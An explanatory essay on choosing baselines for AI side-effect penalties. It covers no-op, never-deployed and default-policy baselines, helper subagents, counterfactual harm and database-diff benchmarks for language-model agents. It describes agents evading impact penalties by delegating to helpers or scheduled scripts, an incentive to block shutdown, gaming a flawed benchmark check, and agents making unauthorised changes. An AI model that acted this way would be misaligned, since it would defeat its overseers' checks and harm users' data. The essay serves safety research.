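Every baseline built on inaction requires a no-op that exists and does no harm. Outside gridworlds, it is often unclear which of a system's actions, if any, counts as one. Naiff and Goel prefer researchers to state which unsolved problems a method depends on, rather than assume those problems are solved.

### Three kinds of inaction

"Doing nothing" can mean three things:

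- *sending a null action*: the agent is running and chooses the no-op
- *being off*: the agent's body or hardware is in place, but no program controls it
- *never having been deployed*: nobody ever put the agent into the world

Krakovna and colleagues define the no-op so that the first two coincide for one time step. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) uses the third, with a baseline world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on.

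To make that world definite, they imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The system compares its predictions if the signal arrives with its predictions if the gas blocks it. The chance of a blockage can be as small as the designers like, because the comparison uses conditional probabilities, which do not depend on how likely the condition is.

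But people who press a switch and get no response will probably press it again. The world "without the AI" would then contain the AI a few minutes later, as well as engineers wondering why the first attempt failed. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest ways to make the system ignore these later attempts. They also suggest sealing it in a box so that nobody can see whether it is running, which would keep the effects of its mere existence as small as possible.

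An agent's presence can change its environment even if nobody sees the agent. In SafeLife, the eight cells around the agent stay frozen even when it does nothing. *SafeLife 1.0* gives a practical reason: a single living cell would otherwise die before the agent could place a second one beside it. A *blinker* is a row of three living cells that normally flips between horizontal and vertical at every step. If the agent starts next to one end of a blinker, the cell at that end can't die as it normally would, so the pattern has four living cells after one step and five after two.

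If the baseline is a null action, the blinker is ruined in the comparison world too, so the agent can stand there without a penalty. If the baseline is a world without the agent, the blinker is intact and standing still counts as damage. With a null-action baseline, a penalty on changes in both directions would even apply when the agent steps away in time to save the pattern.

### Systems without a neutral action

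A recommender system chooses what visitors see on the front page of a shop or video site, and it has to show something. Leaving the page empty would drive visitors away, so it is one of the most drastic choices available. A designer could instead treat a list of the most popular videos, or a random list, as the default. Suppose a video gets 5,000 views with the recommender, 8,000 with the popularity list and 1,000 with the random list. The recommender's measured effect on the video is then a loss of 3,000 views or a gain of 4,000, depending on which list counts as doing nothing.

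If a robot arm is controlled by setting each motor's torque, or turning force, its apparent no-op is to set every torque to zero. An arm holding a vase would then drop it. With the last-step baseline, the vase is already falling in the comparison world. If the arm can't catch it, no state with an intact vase is reachable there, so the robot could throw the vase at a wall without being penalized for breaking it.

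Other arms receive target positions instead of torques. If the program sends no new target, the motors keep holding the vase, so a null action is safe. But many of these arms go limp when they lose power, so being off is unsafe.

A null action that is harmless in itself can have large effects when people rely on the agent. Suppose a hospital monitor sends a signal every minute to report that a patient is well, and nurses come running when the signal stops. If the monitor does nothing, it raises an alarm. Or suppose an AI system has answered a company's letters for a year. If it stops answering for a day, customers go without replies, but if the company had never installed it, clerks would presumably be answering the letters. Switching the agent off therefore leads to a different outcome than never having deployed it.

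### The winding road

Lindner and colleagues accept that inaction is safe for many agents, such as a cleaning robot, but not for one that has to keep controlling something. An agent that stops steering a car on a highway will probably crash.

When doing nothing would cause a crash, a side-effect penalty can miss other damage. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where a no-op at any point would lead to a crash. The penalty compares the agent's effects with that crash, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

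How much the penalty shrinks depends on how long the imagined inaction lasts. Suppose the program simulates an idle future with γ = 0.99, and the car is beyond saving after three steps. Those three steps carry 3% of the weight in the rollout average, so if reachability is undiscounted, the stain lowers the value of each clean-seat state by 0.03 instead of 1. If the program simulates no future and a time step lasts a tenth of a second, the car can still recover after one idle step, so the stain incurs its full penalty. But the program then misses the delayed damage that rollouts are meant to catch.

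A penalty on changes in both directions, as in attainable utility preservation, does worse. Suppose the agent could get 10 from an auxiliary reward function if it steers, 9.5 if it steers and spills the coffee, and 0 if it lets go of the wheel.

| Action | Attainable utility | Penalty for changes in both directions | Penalty for losses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer carefully | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Steer and spill the coffee | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
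| Let go of the wheel | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Spilling the coffee *lowers* the penalty, because it brings the car slightly closer to being a wreck. Letting go of the wheel removes the penalty altogether. *SafeLife 1.0* warns that a driving agent might conclude that this is the least disruptive thing to do. Penalising only losses removes the agent's reason to crash, but it still has no reason to protect the upholstery.

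Measuring inaction from the start of the episode helps if the car is parked then, since an idle agent would leave it parked. As Lindner and colleagues point out, it doesn't help if the agent takes over from a human driver at full speed. A world in which nobody deployed the agent would then be a much better comparison, because the human would still be driving, but the program would need a model of how that person drives.

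### Chaotic environments

In chaotic systems such as the weather, even a harmless no-op can be useless as a baseline. Adjusting the penalty weight β can't solve this problem, as a simple model shows.

Suppose that any two different actions lead to futures with no exact state in common, and that 60% of all states are reachable from the baseline state. If the agent does anything at all, it can no longer reach any of those states, so the relative reachability penalty is 0.6 whether it walks around a vase or through it. Suppose also that the task is worth 20 and the penalty applies once. If the penalty weight β is 100, the penalty is 60 for either route, and the agent stays where it is. If β is 10, the penalty is 6 for either route, so the agent acts but has no reason to spare the vase. The switch happens at a β of about 33, and no value of β makes the agent both do the task and prefer the route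 around the vase.

Armstrong and Levinstein describe a similar danger. If a designer starts with a very large penalty weight and lowers it until the system does something useful, the system may go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. One reason they give is that if people notice the AI has done anything, they may report and discuss it, and that discussion may affect economic policy or later AI development.

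Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing probabilities instead of outcomes. Suppose an AI system makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice, who wins. The effect is enormous, but they think it should not count as a high impact, because many minor events could have swung such an election. If the system estimates that Alice has a 50% chance of winning whichever breakfast it serves, the difference in probability is 0.

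This depends on what the system can predict. If it knows the voter well enough to predict that Alice has a 90% chance of winning with apricots and 10% with biscuits, the difference is 0.8. That seems right, because the system can now choose the winner. But it also makes the size of the penalty depend on the system's own forecasts. Armstrong and Levinstein worry about what would happen if a system modified the part of itself that makes those forecasts.

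They also propose describing the world coarsely, using millions or billions of varied measurements such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same measurements count as the same, even if their atoms are arranged differently. In the model above, a still coarser description solves the problem completely. If the only two states are "vase whole" and "vase broken", the agent can keep the vase whole in any weather, and only walking through the vase incurs a penalty.

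Lindner and colleagues doubt that coarse descriptions are enough in general. Air pressure is part of the weather, so chaos can show up in coarse measurements too. A more advanced system might also switch to finer descriptions because they improve its predictions, and the designer would then lose control over the level of detail. Lindner and colleagues add that chaos is less of a problem when it follows only from unusual actions. A penalty can prevent the agent from firing a weapon with unpredictable consequences without disrupting its normal work, but if simply moving has such consequences, the penalty keeps the agent from doing its job.

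For testing, *SafeLife 1.0* replaces the single idle state used in training with a thousand. At the end of an episode, the program runs the world forward for 1,000 more steps and records how often each cell contains each type of life. It does the same for a world in which the agent never acted, then compares the two averages. Two idle runs of a level with random cells still differ by about 10% of the average number of those cells. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of states, so reducing it to 1% would take 100,000 states.

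Noise from the random spawners hardly affects the test score, because the score ignores the yellow cells they produce. A training penalty has to count those cells, and Partnership on AI warns that the constantly changing patterns can obscure the signal an agent is supposed to learn from.

The benchmark's overall score also shows when it makes sense to treat idleness as neutral. It is

75 · reward + 25 · (1 − length/1000) − 200 · side effects

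where reward and side effects are fractions between 0 and 1 and length is the number of steps. An agent that never acts scores 0. One that earns the full reward in 500 steps scores 87.5 if it disrupts nothing, but falls below 0 if it disrupts more than about 44% of the existing patterns. Here doing nothing really is better than doing the job recklessly. Nobody could score a driving agent this way, because the agent that never acts would be the one that crashes.

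### Helpers that act for an idle agent

An agent can also make its own inaction meaningless by first building something that acts in its place. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) gives an example in a gridworld where parts for a second robot lie nearby. The agent earns a reward when any robot steps on a blue button. The penalty, a form of attainable utility preservation, measures changes in the agent's ability to get a robot onto a red button.

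With the last-step baseline, the agent proceeds as follows.

1. It assembles the second robot without legs. The agent's own distance to the red button stays the same, so there is no penalty. If the button is eight steps away and γ is 0.9, for instance, the attainable utility is 0.43 before and after.
2. It programs the helper to stand still for two turns and then do whatever serves the agent's task.
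3. It attaches the legs and switches the helper on. The quickest way to the red button is still for the agent to walk there, and the helper will not move soon enough to interfere, so again there is no penalty.
4. From then on, the agent chooses the no-op at every step.

When the agent chooses the no-op, the program subtracts a number from itself, so the penalty is 0 whatever the helper is doing.

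Rollouts make this harder but don't always prevent it. If the program simulates a future in which the agent follows some other policy, such as walking to the red button, the helper can watch the agent and behave well for as long as the agent follows that policy, which the real agent never does. If the simulated agent does nothing, the trick fails because the real agent is idle too, and the helper can't tell the two situations apart.

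Counting inaction from the start of the episode restrains the helper further, though not completely. Suppose the penalty discourages the agent from getting too close to the red button, since that would increase its power to press it. The agent can evade the penalty by giving up control of the helper, which can then walk right past the button without changing the agent's own power. *Subagents and impact measures* concludes in its summary tables that helpers let an agent become stronger than the penalty should allow, but not weaker.

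That suits relative reachability with this baseline fairly well, since it counts only losses of reachability. If the helper smashes a vase, the agent can no longer reach any state with a whole vase, so the penalty rises even though the agent stood still.

A designer might want to include the helper's abilities in the penalty, but would first need a rule for recognising helpers. In Armstrong's example, the agent sets a boulder rolling towards the blue button. The boulder does the helper's job, but it makes no sense to ask what it could achieve if it decided to turn south.

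### Language-model agents with tools

A language-model agent acts by writing requests, such as a command to run or a message to send, which another program carries out. At least four things could count as its no-op: making no request, refusing the task, asking the user a question, or handing the task back.

Suppose such an agent is moving 400 customer records to a new database by copying each record and then deleting the original. After 250 records, it finds a problem.

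| Possible no-op | Records at that moment | What probably happens next |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 250 in the new database, 150 in the old | The user may not notice until something fails |
| Refusal | the same | The user learns that the agent objects and looks for another way |
| Question | the same | The user stops other work to answer, and the answer decides what the agent does |
| Handing back | the same | The user finishes the job or reverses it |

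All four initially leave the records in the same condition, so a single-step comparison can't distinguish them. Their results differ later only because a person responds differently. Simulating the idle future therefore requires predicting that person's response. If the user would finish the job by hand, the old database ends up empty in the idle future too, and the agent incurs no lasting penalty for emptying it.

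The length of a no-op is also arbitrary. A gridworld changes once per action, while an office changes whether or not a language model is writing. A one-second no-op has no effect on the half-moved records, but one that lasts all night may leave the shop unable to process the next morning's orders.

In some jobs, doing nothing is a decision. If an agent reviews payments and the bank releases every payment that nobody blocks within an hour, the agent approves a fraudulent payment by staying silent. Asking a question is safer in that case, but if asking is defined as the no-op, questions carry no penalty. An agent with a large penalty weight would then ask about everything instead of acting.

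Armstrong's argument applies even when the agent builds very little. An agent can schedule a script to delete files at midnight and make no further requests. When the script runs, the agent is idle under any of the four definitions.

Some assistants have something close to a true no-op. Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant, for example, can withhold a suggestion, and the programmer keeps typing. Overman and Bayati did not need a no-op because they compared the agent's proposed action with a cautious alternative. Experiments in gridworlds with a built-in no-op do not show which default to choose for a language-model agent.

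### Is inaction still the natural comparison?

None of these cases shows that inaction is the wrong comparison for finding out what an agent caused. To find out whether a robot broke a vase, we ask whether the vase would be whole without the robot. Any other default assumes a standard of proper behaviour. If the default is careful driving, for example, a careful driver counts as having no effects, even though the passengers have crossed the city. And if the default policy itself causes damage, the comparison leaves out that damage.

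On this view, the winding road is not a counterexample to the inaction baseline. A driver who keeps steering does keep the passengers alive, so the baseline correctly counts their survival as an effect of steering. The mistake is to penalise the driver for that effect, or to excuse the spilled coffee because a crash would have been worse.

Still, "without the agent" can describe more than one world. For a car, it could mean that the driver falls asleep at the wheel or that the car never leaves the garage. A training episode has a definite start from which to imagine the agent absent, but a person's life or a service that has run for years has many possible starting points. Comparing one agent at a time also misses what many do together. Removing any one car from a thousand-car traffic jam would barely shorten it, even though the cars together cause the jam. Armstrong and Levinstein mention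 the same risk for AI systems that each have a low impact but together have a large one.

To decide whether a careless driver caused an injury, courts usually ask what would have happened if the driver had taken reasonable care, not if the driver had been absent. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown has done nothing, so measured against a baseline of doing nothing, the lifeguard had no effect. *SafeLife 1.0* acknowledges that a full account of an agent's effects would require theories of causality and moral responsibility, and instead uses a measure that fits its own environment.

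A designer who chooses "never deployed" as the baseline still has to decide how to imagine it. Armstrong and Levinstein ask what the world would probably be like *given that* the start signal failed, and note that someone interested in causes might prefer a different kind of supposition. A failed signal is evidence that the wiring may be faulty, so the engineers have a reason to take the machine apart. If we instead imagine the same world with only the signal removed, we have to decide whether the engineers would notice.

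## What can serve as the baseline instead?

When doing nothing ends in a crash, a designer can use some other behaviour or state as the baseline. The options range from a hand-written driving program to no baseline. A slightly longer version of the winding-road example shows how they differ.

### A drive with coffee and a sandwich

An agent is driving a passenger along a winding road. An open cup of coffee is in the cup holder, and the passenger is about to take a sandwich out of a compartment and eat it. The agent can drive carefully, or it can take the next bend fast, which saves a few seconds but spills the coffee over the seat. It can also drive carefully and lock the compartment so that the sandwich stays uneaten.

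Suppose stains are permanent and reachability is not discounted. The seat is clean or stained and the sandwich is whole or eaten, which makes four states. In a fifth state the car is wrecked, and the agent can never leave that state. At the start, the agent can reach all five. If it drives carefully, the passenger eats the sandwich and three states remain reachable. If it also spills the coffee, two remain. If it instead locks the compartment, it can still reach all five, because it can unlock it later.

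The table gives the relative reachability penalty for each choice. With no baseline, the penalty is the share of all states that the agent can't reach.

| Baseline | Drive carefully | Spill the coffee | Lock the sandwich away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting go of the wheel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hand-written lane-keeping program | 0 | 1/5 | 0 |
| Policy learned from careful drivers | 0 | 1/5 | 0 |
| Policy learned from drivers who always spill | 0 | 0 | 0 |
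| Passenger's expectation of a careful drive | 0 | 1/5 | 0 |
| "Drive carefully" as a set default action | 0 | 1/5 | 0 |
| Previous state | 2/5 | 3/5 | 0 |
| No baseline | 2/5 | 3/5 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the agent is penalised for the spill, but it can avoid a penalty of 2/5 by keeping the passenger from eating. This incentive to interfere is twice as large as the incentive not to spill. With careful driving as the baseline, the agent gains nothing by locking the compartment. A penalty on changes in both directions would discourage locking it, because an uneaten sandwich keeps two extra states reachable.

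### Hand-written and learned drivers

A designer can use a lane-keeping program as the baseline by running it in a simulation in place of the agent's last action and comparing the results. Krakovna and colleagues suggested following the road as a better default than the no-op, but warned that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts design a policy known to be safe, though this takes a long time and is not always feasible. They think side-effect penalties can't be used for tasks that need continuous control until this problem is solved.

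A simple program can easily fail as a baseline. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes a car that keeps moving at a constant speed unless the agent brakes. If the agent takes the no-op at a red light, the car hits a pedestrian. With the last-step baseline, the agent is not penalised for hitting the pedestrian and would probably be penalised for stopping. A program that only keeps the car in its lane would also hit the pedestrian, because the road is straight. The designer has to add rules for traffic lights, then pedestrians, then fallen trees, and ends up writing a complete driving program.

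In the comments on Vika's post, Turner proposed training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens. The agent would then be penalized for departing from that policy, and would in effect be improving on it. This saves the designer from writing rules, but someone still has to choose the examples or rewards that the simple policy learns from.

The agent can do any damage that the simple policy does without a penalty. If one in ten of the recorded drivers spills the coffee and the policy copies one of them at random, the clean-seat state has a baseline reachability of 0.9, and the average penalty for a spill falls only from 0.2 to 0.18. But if every driver spills the coffee, the penalty disappears. The policy may also fail on roads unlike those in its training data, and then the baseline may again be a wrecked car.

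### What people expected

The designer could instead use the outcome people expected from the agent as the baseline. A passenger who orders a taxi expects to arrive with a clean seat and to eat the sandwich in peace, so this baseline handles both cases correctly. However, it requires a model of people's expectations, which is also a model of an imagined world, so the difficulty of counterfactuals remains.

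People have no expectations about most details, such as how much the tyres will wear. They also get used to bad service. A passenger whose coffee spills every morning will come to expect it, and the penalty for spilling it will shrink. An agent could exploit this by announcing at the start of the trip that it will spill the coffee. The designer could prevent that by recording people's expectations before the agent starts work, but the record would soon be out of date.

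### The previous state

The state just before the action is the easiest baseline to obtain, because the agent has already observed it and needs no human input or prediction. A commenter on Vika's post suggested it for the red-light example. Braking changes the present situation much less than killing a pedestrian does, so the comparison favours braking.

But the world also changes without the agent. Like the starting-state baseline, the previous-state baseline attributes every such change to the agent, although only for one step at a time. This gives the agent in the table a reason to lock the sandwich away.

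Turner liked the idea but pointed out that it gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid being switched off. Suppose an agent could obtain 10 from an auxiliary reward function while running and 0 after a shutdown. If it lets people switch it off, its attainable utility falls by 10 compared with the previous state. If it blocks the switch, its attainable utility stays at 10 and there is no penalty. With the no-op as the baseline, waiting for the shutdown incurs no penalty, because waiting is the no-op.

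### A default action for each situation

Medicine already has a practice of choosing the comparison to suit the question. To find out whether a drug is harmful, researchers compare it with a placebo. To find out whether a doctor was negligent, they compare the treatment with what doctors normally do. In 2022, Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm*, built a formal definition of harm on this idea. If a person receives utility U from the actual outcome and would have received U* after the default action, the harm is

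h = E[max(U* − U, 0)]

The expected value averages over everything that might have followed the default action, *given what actually happened*. Suppose half of all patients with a disease die without treatment. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%, so the survival rate is the same. With no treatment as the default, the first treatment causes no harm, while the second causes a harm of 0.1 because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered without treatment.

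An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between the two treatments. Richens and colleagues show that the gain in expected utility over the default always equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm, which is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 for the first treatment and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for the second. To make an agent prefer the first, they subtract λ · h from its utility, where λ is a weight like β in a side-effect penalty.

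Penalizing harm differs from ordinary caution about risk. Suppose Alice has invested $80 and can expect a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it, or make a trade that is certain to add $10. An assistant that penalizes variance never chooses the trade and may cancel the investment, because it treats ordinary market losses as if it had caused them. With Alice's unchanged investment as the default, an assistant that penalizes harm makes the trade if λ is above about 12.

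Like relative reachability, the definition ignores improvements. But it measures what a person values, so it can also count interference as harm. Suppose the passenger rates a careful drive at 10, a drive with a stained seat at 6 and a drive without the sandwich at 7. If careful driving is the default, the harm is 4 for the spill and 3 for locking the sandwich away, whereas the reachability penalty for locking it away was 0.

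It also handles random events the way Krakovna and colleagues wanted but could achieve only in a simulation. The calculation conditions on what actually happened, so it accounts for a visitor who was going to break the vase anyway.

To calculate harm this way, the designer has to supply the person's utility function and a causal model of the environment, although Richens and colleagues say that one can still calculate upper bounds on the harm when the model is unknown. The choice of default can also change whether an action counts as harmful. If a doctor withholds the first treatment, the harm is 0 when the default is no treatment but 0.3 when the default is to give it, since it could have cured 60% of the half who would have died.

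Overman and Bayati, who carry the attainable-utility penalty over to language-model agents, likewise leave the choice of the baseline action to the designer.

### How much good behaviour should the baseline contain?

Researchers disagree about what a baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues write that it "should represent a safe policy". Krakovna and colleagues write in their 2020 paper that it should represent what happens by default, even if the results are bad, because the agent didn't cause them. When a commenter asked whether a baseline should be judged by how good it is, Vika answered that specifying what *should* happen usually requires human input for each environment, which these penalties are meant to avoid.

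Every baseline in the table that gets both cases right includes an idea of good driving. That idea is useless for a forklift or a kitchen robot, so the designer would need a new baseline for each. At the extreme, the baseline would completely describe how the agent should behave. A designer who had such a description could tell the agent to follow it and would not need a penalty.

Still, a baseline that uses a little task knowledge can cover many side effects. The lane-keeping program contains nothing about coffee or upholstery, but the penalty built on it covers the stained seat and any other lasting damage that lane-keeping would not have caused. A taxi company with thousands of identical cars only has to write such a program once, but the designer of a general-purpose agent that both drives and answers letters would need a separate default for every job.

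Krakovna said in her AXRP interview that there may be no elegant answer and that researchers may have to pick a baseline that is "not too bad in practice". She was more confident that a good penalty would measure changes in the available options than that it would use any of the current baselines.

### Estimating the baseline without a simulator

Whatever default the designer chooses, the program has to estimate what that default would have led to. In their 2020 gridworlds, Krakovna and colleagues used the no-op outcomes the agent had already observed, and assumed no change where it had not observed one.

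This works well in a small world. An agent that picks among five actions at random has only about a 1% chance of never having tried the no-op after 20 visits to a state. But if no state ever recurs, the program never has a record to use, so its imagined idle world never changes. The idle-since-start baseline then becomes the starting state, and the last-step baseline becomes the previous state. On the sushi belt, the imagined dish would never reach the person, so the agent would again have a reason to take the real one.

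A large environment therefore needs a network that predicts the result of the default action from similar states. Vika notes that the network doesn't have to predict the results of other actions. Collecting the data can be dangerous when the default is a no-op, because a driving agent has to let go of the wheel to learn what happens, whereas it can try lane-keeping safely.

The idle-since-start baseline also depends on how much time has passed, so two visits to the same state can incur different penalties. But standard learning methods assume the *Markov property*, which here means that the penalty depends only on the current state and not on how the agent got there. Vika suggests picking one state at random from the idle future and keeping it as the baseline. Another option is to compare the agent's policy with idleness once, at the start, by simulating both for a random number of steps,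 but this needs a complete model of the environment.

The program can also skip the prediction and learn the *value* of the no-op directly, as attainable utility preservation does for its auxiliary goals. For reachability, let R(s, a; g) be how well the agent can reach goal g if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. The penalty is

average over g of max(R(s, ∅; g) − R(s, a; g), 0)

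where ∅ is the no-op or any other default action. The program can learn R(s, ∅; g) with the same kind of update as any other reachability, from the steps on which the agent took the default action. It never has to construct the state that would have followed.

Comparing learned values has an advantage when events are random. Suppose the passenger eats the sandwich half the time. If the program samples an imaginary outcome and compares it with the real one, then in a quarter of cases the sandwich is eaten in reality but whole in the imaginary world, and the agent is penalized for a difference it didn't cause. It can avoid this penalty by locking the compartment. Learned values avoid the problem because the values for careful driving and for the default average over the same possibilities, so they are equal.

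Comparing average values also misses some harm. The two medical treatments have the same survival rate, even though one of them kills people who would have lived. The method also covers only one step of the default behaviour, so it misses delayed damage, just as the last-step baseline does without rollouts.

### An untouched copy

Software, unlike a road, can be copied, so a saved copy can serve as the baseline. For example, the designer can save the contents of a database before the agent starts work and compare the two versions afterward. If nobody else uses the database in the meantime, the saved copy is exactly what would have existed without the agent, so the designer doesn't need a no-op or a model.

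Researchers already test language-model agents this way. *ProST* (2025) describes an early example from 2024, AppWorld, which has 750 tasks in simplified versions of nine applications such as Gmail and Spotify. After each task, a program checks the final database against handwritten assertions. These can also require unrelated records to stay unchanged, but they cover only the records somebody thought to include.

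In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) apply a stricter rule. They built replicas of four office services (Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar) and wrote 224 tasks. In one, the agent has to delete a misfiled copy of a document and leave the properly filed one in place. A program compares the whole database before and after the task and lists every record that the agent added, deleted or changed. The agent fails if it makes any change the task didn't require, except to a short list of ignored fields such as timestamps.

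Of the nine models tested, DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, passing 76% of the tasks, while Llama 4 Scout passed 29%. These figures do not isolate side effects, since an agent also fails if it leaves the work unfinished. *ClawsBench* (2026) also compares the databases of five mock services before and after the agent acts, but it gives partial credit and subtracts safety penalties.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the two kinds of failure separately. Its benchmark has 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a list of the changes the user has authorised. A program extracts every successful change from the record of the agent's actions, replays the changes on the initial state to see whether the agent reached the goal, and checks each one against the list. In a typical failure, the user asks for a reply to a customer and the agent also comments on an internal ticket.

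The study ran 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, once on each task.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 89.2% |
| Runs with an unauthorised change | 15.2% |
| Runs with an unauthorised change visible to outsiders | 7.6% |
| Successful runs with an unauthorised change | 12.8% |
| The same, without the ambiguous tasks | 4.1% |

The 4.1% figure better indicates how often agents damage something while doing a clearly specified task. In the 45 ambiguous tasks, the agent is supposed to ask a question first, so any change counts as unauthorised. These tasks also have no goal that the agent could fail to reach, so they raise the rate among successful runs. Success rate is also a poor measure of how careful an agent is. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of its runs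 and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

The study argues that checking the goal in the final state is not enough. This is true of benchmarks that check only the records the task was meant to change. *Agent-Diff*'s rule would catch an extra comment on a ticket, because the comment remains in the database. But comparing final states can still miss changes that the agent has reversed. If an agent cancels a meeting and then restores it, the calendar may look untouched even though everyone invited has received two confusing messages.

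The copy must also be protected from errors and from the agent. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examines a benchmark whose scoring function resets the database, replays the correct solution, and leaves the result in place. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own program, but a separate program that reads the database afterwards finds the correct solution instead of the agent's work. In one test, an agent that changed nothing and only said goodbye passed the database check. *ClawsBench* restricts its agents' permissions so that they can't read the answers, and reports attempts to get around the restrictions.

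An exact copy provides a baseline, but someone still has to specify which changes the task required. *Agent-Diff* and *Task Success Is Not Enough* both do this task by task. The number of changed records is also a poor measure of damage. Renaming a thousand files counts as a thousand changes, even though a short script can reverse them, while deleting the only copy of a contract counts as one. A reachability measure would rank the deletion as worse, but none of these benchmarks uses one.

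In a live office, colleagues and customers change the database while the agent works, so a saved copy has the same faults as a starting-state baseline. A designer could instead run a second copy that receives the same incoming orders and emails. This works for events that don't depend on the agent, but a customer's complaint about something the agent wrote shouldn't reach the copy, so the program has to filter out messages that the agent caused.

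Saved copies also make *rollback* possible, which means restoring the earlier state after an agent has done damage. Restoring a whole database erases everyone else's work since the copy was made, so a careful system would reverse only the agent's own changes. Even that is impossible if others have since built on those changes. Rollback also cannot undo effects outside the database, such as a sent email. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, half of the runs with unauthorised changes had such effects on someone outside the workspace.
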